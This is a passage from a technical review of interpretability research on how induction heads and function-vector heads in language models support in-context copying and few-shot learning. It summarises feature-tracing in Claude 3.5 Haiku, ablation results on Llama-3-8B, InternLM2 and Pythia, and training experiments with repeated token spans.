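Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced such a match inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions, called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If the stream at the current position is $\sum_f a_f v_f$ and the stream at an earlier position is $\sum_g b_g v_g$, the attention score becomes

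$$\sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g$$

plus bias and error terms. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score.

The prompt mentioned an Aunt Sally in its first sentence and broke off in the second, right after the word "Aunt". The model correctly predicted "Sally" as the next word. First, some heads copied information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Their attention scores came mainly from features for a first name at "Sally" and for a title before a name at "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular, then copied "Sally". The textbook circuit has the same steps, but these heads matched broader categories instead of exact tokens.

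Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in its effect on the attention scores of the relevant heads. The model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts instead. To get this result, they had to suppress the feature in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the disrupted ones. Ablating a single head in such a model would therefore make induction look much less important than it is.

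The model uses exact matching alongside the broader kind. When "Aunt Mary" appeared again after "Aunt Mary Sue", the model predicted "Sue". One contribution to the score paired "Mary" with "token after Mary", and a separate one paired two features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, so they do not show how much it matters for the previous-token step.

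*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that early induction heads in the same model often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match across languages, opposites or kinship terms. One head matched rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". The query feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. Although the match was approximate, the head copied the line break exactly, as a literal induction head would.

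This fits the view in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that attention scores are high when query and key features align in a small shared subspace. The head needs no new mechanism to match by meaning if earlier layers supply suitable features. Feed-forward layers are plausible candidates for supplying them, since they can recognise combinations and map different words to a common representation, as they seem to do for successor heads. However, neither Anthropic study tested whether removing a feed-forward layer destroys the match.

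Models can also use different heads to copy by meaning and to copy exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. Concept heads support tasks such as translating single words, while token heads are vital for copying nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is hard to explain if the same heads do both kinds of copying, and it means that a test on random tokens measures only exact-token copying.

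### Removing induction heads from larger models

"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several solved examples and the model must solve a new one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads matter for this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated four times, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages from ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

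*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) does not rank heads by copying score, because nearly all heads seem to copy to some extent. When Bansal and colleagues pruned heads by copying score, total copying ability declined almost linearly from the first heads removed.

In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to assign word pairs to one of four labels according to their categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova also tried a more selective intervention, attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to tokens that followed ones similar to the current token.

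| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 1% of heads removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternation, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| InternLM2-20B, alternation, 10 examples | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3% | 67.9% | 65.4% | 76.8% |

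One per cent of Llama's 1,024 heads is only about ten heads, so the effect is concentrated in a small part of the model. Removing 3 per cent reduced Llama's accuracy on alternation to 51.5 per cent, close to guessing. Results on ordinary language tasks were similar but less consistent. When Llama had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing 1 per cent of induction heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. Hate speech detection showed no such difference.

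In InternLM2, blocking the induction pattern hurt performance more than ablating the heads in all four-label and alternation tests. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads depend on the pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that blocking makes a head attend to the wrong tokens and add misleading information, while ablation replaces its output with a harmless average.

### Function-vector heads

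Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. A function vector is thus a kind of task vector. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as producing antonyms, then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

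They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads for induction and the top 2 per cent for function vectors did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The two measures were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure. Ablating the top induction heads might therefore harm few-shot learning only because some of them also carry function vectors.

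To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

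The result changed when they measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, as Olsson and colleagues had. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as models grew. The two measures of in-context learning therefore depend on different heads, which resolves much of the apparent conflict.

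Crosbie and Shutova's ablations did not exclude function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt's objection applies to those ablations. Attention knockout partly answers the objection, since it left the heads in place and blocked only induction-like attention. But it also blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons that followed similar tokens, and a function-vector head may need to attend to some of those. The choice of tasks also matters, because a model can copy labels such as "Foo" directly from the prompt, but to translate a new word it has to produce something that the examples do not contain.

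Some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt classed as function-vector heads might be induction heads that match examples by meaning, because their study scored induction on repeated random tokens. Luger and colleagues note that scores based on exact tokens do not track this looser kind of induction. However, adding a fixed function vector to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy in most models. The vector is an average over other prompts, so it cannot contain an answer copied from the current one. Later layers must combine it with the new input, much as the last feed-forward layer in the pair-recall circuit combines a task vector with the current state. Yin and Steinhardt did not trace which layers do this.

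The comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because they were selected for their effect on correct answers in few-shot tasks, while induction heads were selected only for where they attend. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

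Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in the context, and said only that induction heads might account for most of it in large models. Yin and Steinhardt's results support an important role for induction heads on that measure, but don't establish that they account for most of it. The results count against the stronger claim that literal induction heads drive most few-shot learning in larger models.

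### Training models to form more induction heads

If induction heads limit few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by mixing repeated spans of 20 random tokens into ordinary training text. The chance of inserting a span before each piece of text started at 50 per cent and fell to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

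At 130 million and 500 million parameters, models trained with the inserted spans had induction heads in earlier layers than models trained on text alone, but few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained on text alone did best on a set of simple function tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. It also had stronger early induction heads, so the claim that the inserted spans "reliably" increase induction activity does not hold at every size.

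Sabry and Belz then ablated the highest-scoring induction head in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the function tasks:

| Parameters | Text only: induction heads | Text only: random heads | Repeated spans added: induction heads | Repeated spans added: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
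| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on text alone depended more on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the inserted spans create redundant heads that can replace one another. The smallest model's results are noisy, as the 17 per cent gain from removing random heads shows, and the ablations did not exclude function-vector heads. The spans also replaced some natural text, and the models trained with them predicted ordinary text slightly worse at every size. The experiment still shows that a high induction score is a poor indicator of how much a model relies on a head.

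### Interventions on feed-forward layers

Researchers have intervened far less on feed-forward layers than on attention heads. Crosbie and Shutova report that Bansal and colleagues removed up to 70 per cent of the attention heads and 20 per cent of the feed-forward layers from OPT-66B with little loss of few-shot accuracy. Many components are therefore unnecessary for those tasks, but the result does not show whether the remaining feed-forward layers take part in induction. Sabry and Belz hypothesise that larger models may rely more on feed-forward layers and less on a few copying heads.

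The experiment on Pythia-70M, where zeroing a feed-forward layer hurt copying more than zeroing the strongest induction head, comes closer to a direct test, but it changed everything that depended on the layer at once. Olsson and colleagues' two-run method could separate these effects. Removing a feed-forward layer while holding all attention patterns fixed would show what the layer contributes to the copied content and the readout. Removing its output only from the queries and keys of the induction heads would show what it contributes to the match. Running both versions on repeated random tokens and on translated or paraphrased text would show whether feed-forward layers matter mainly for matching by meaning, as the feature studies suggest, or also for literal copying.
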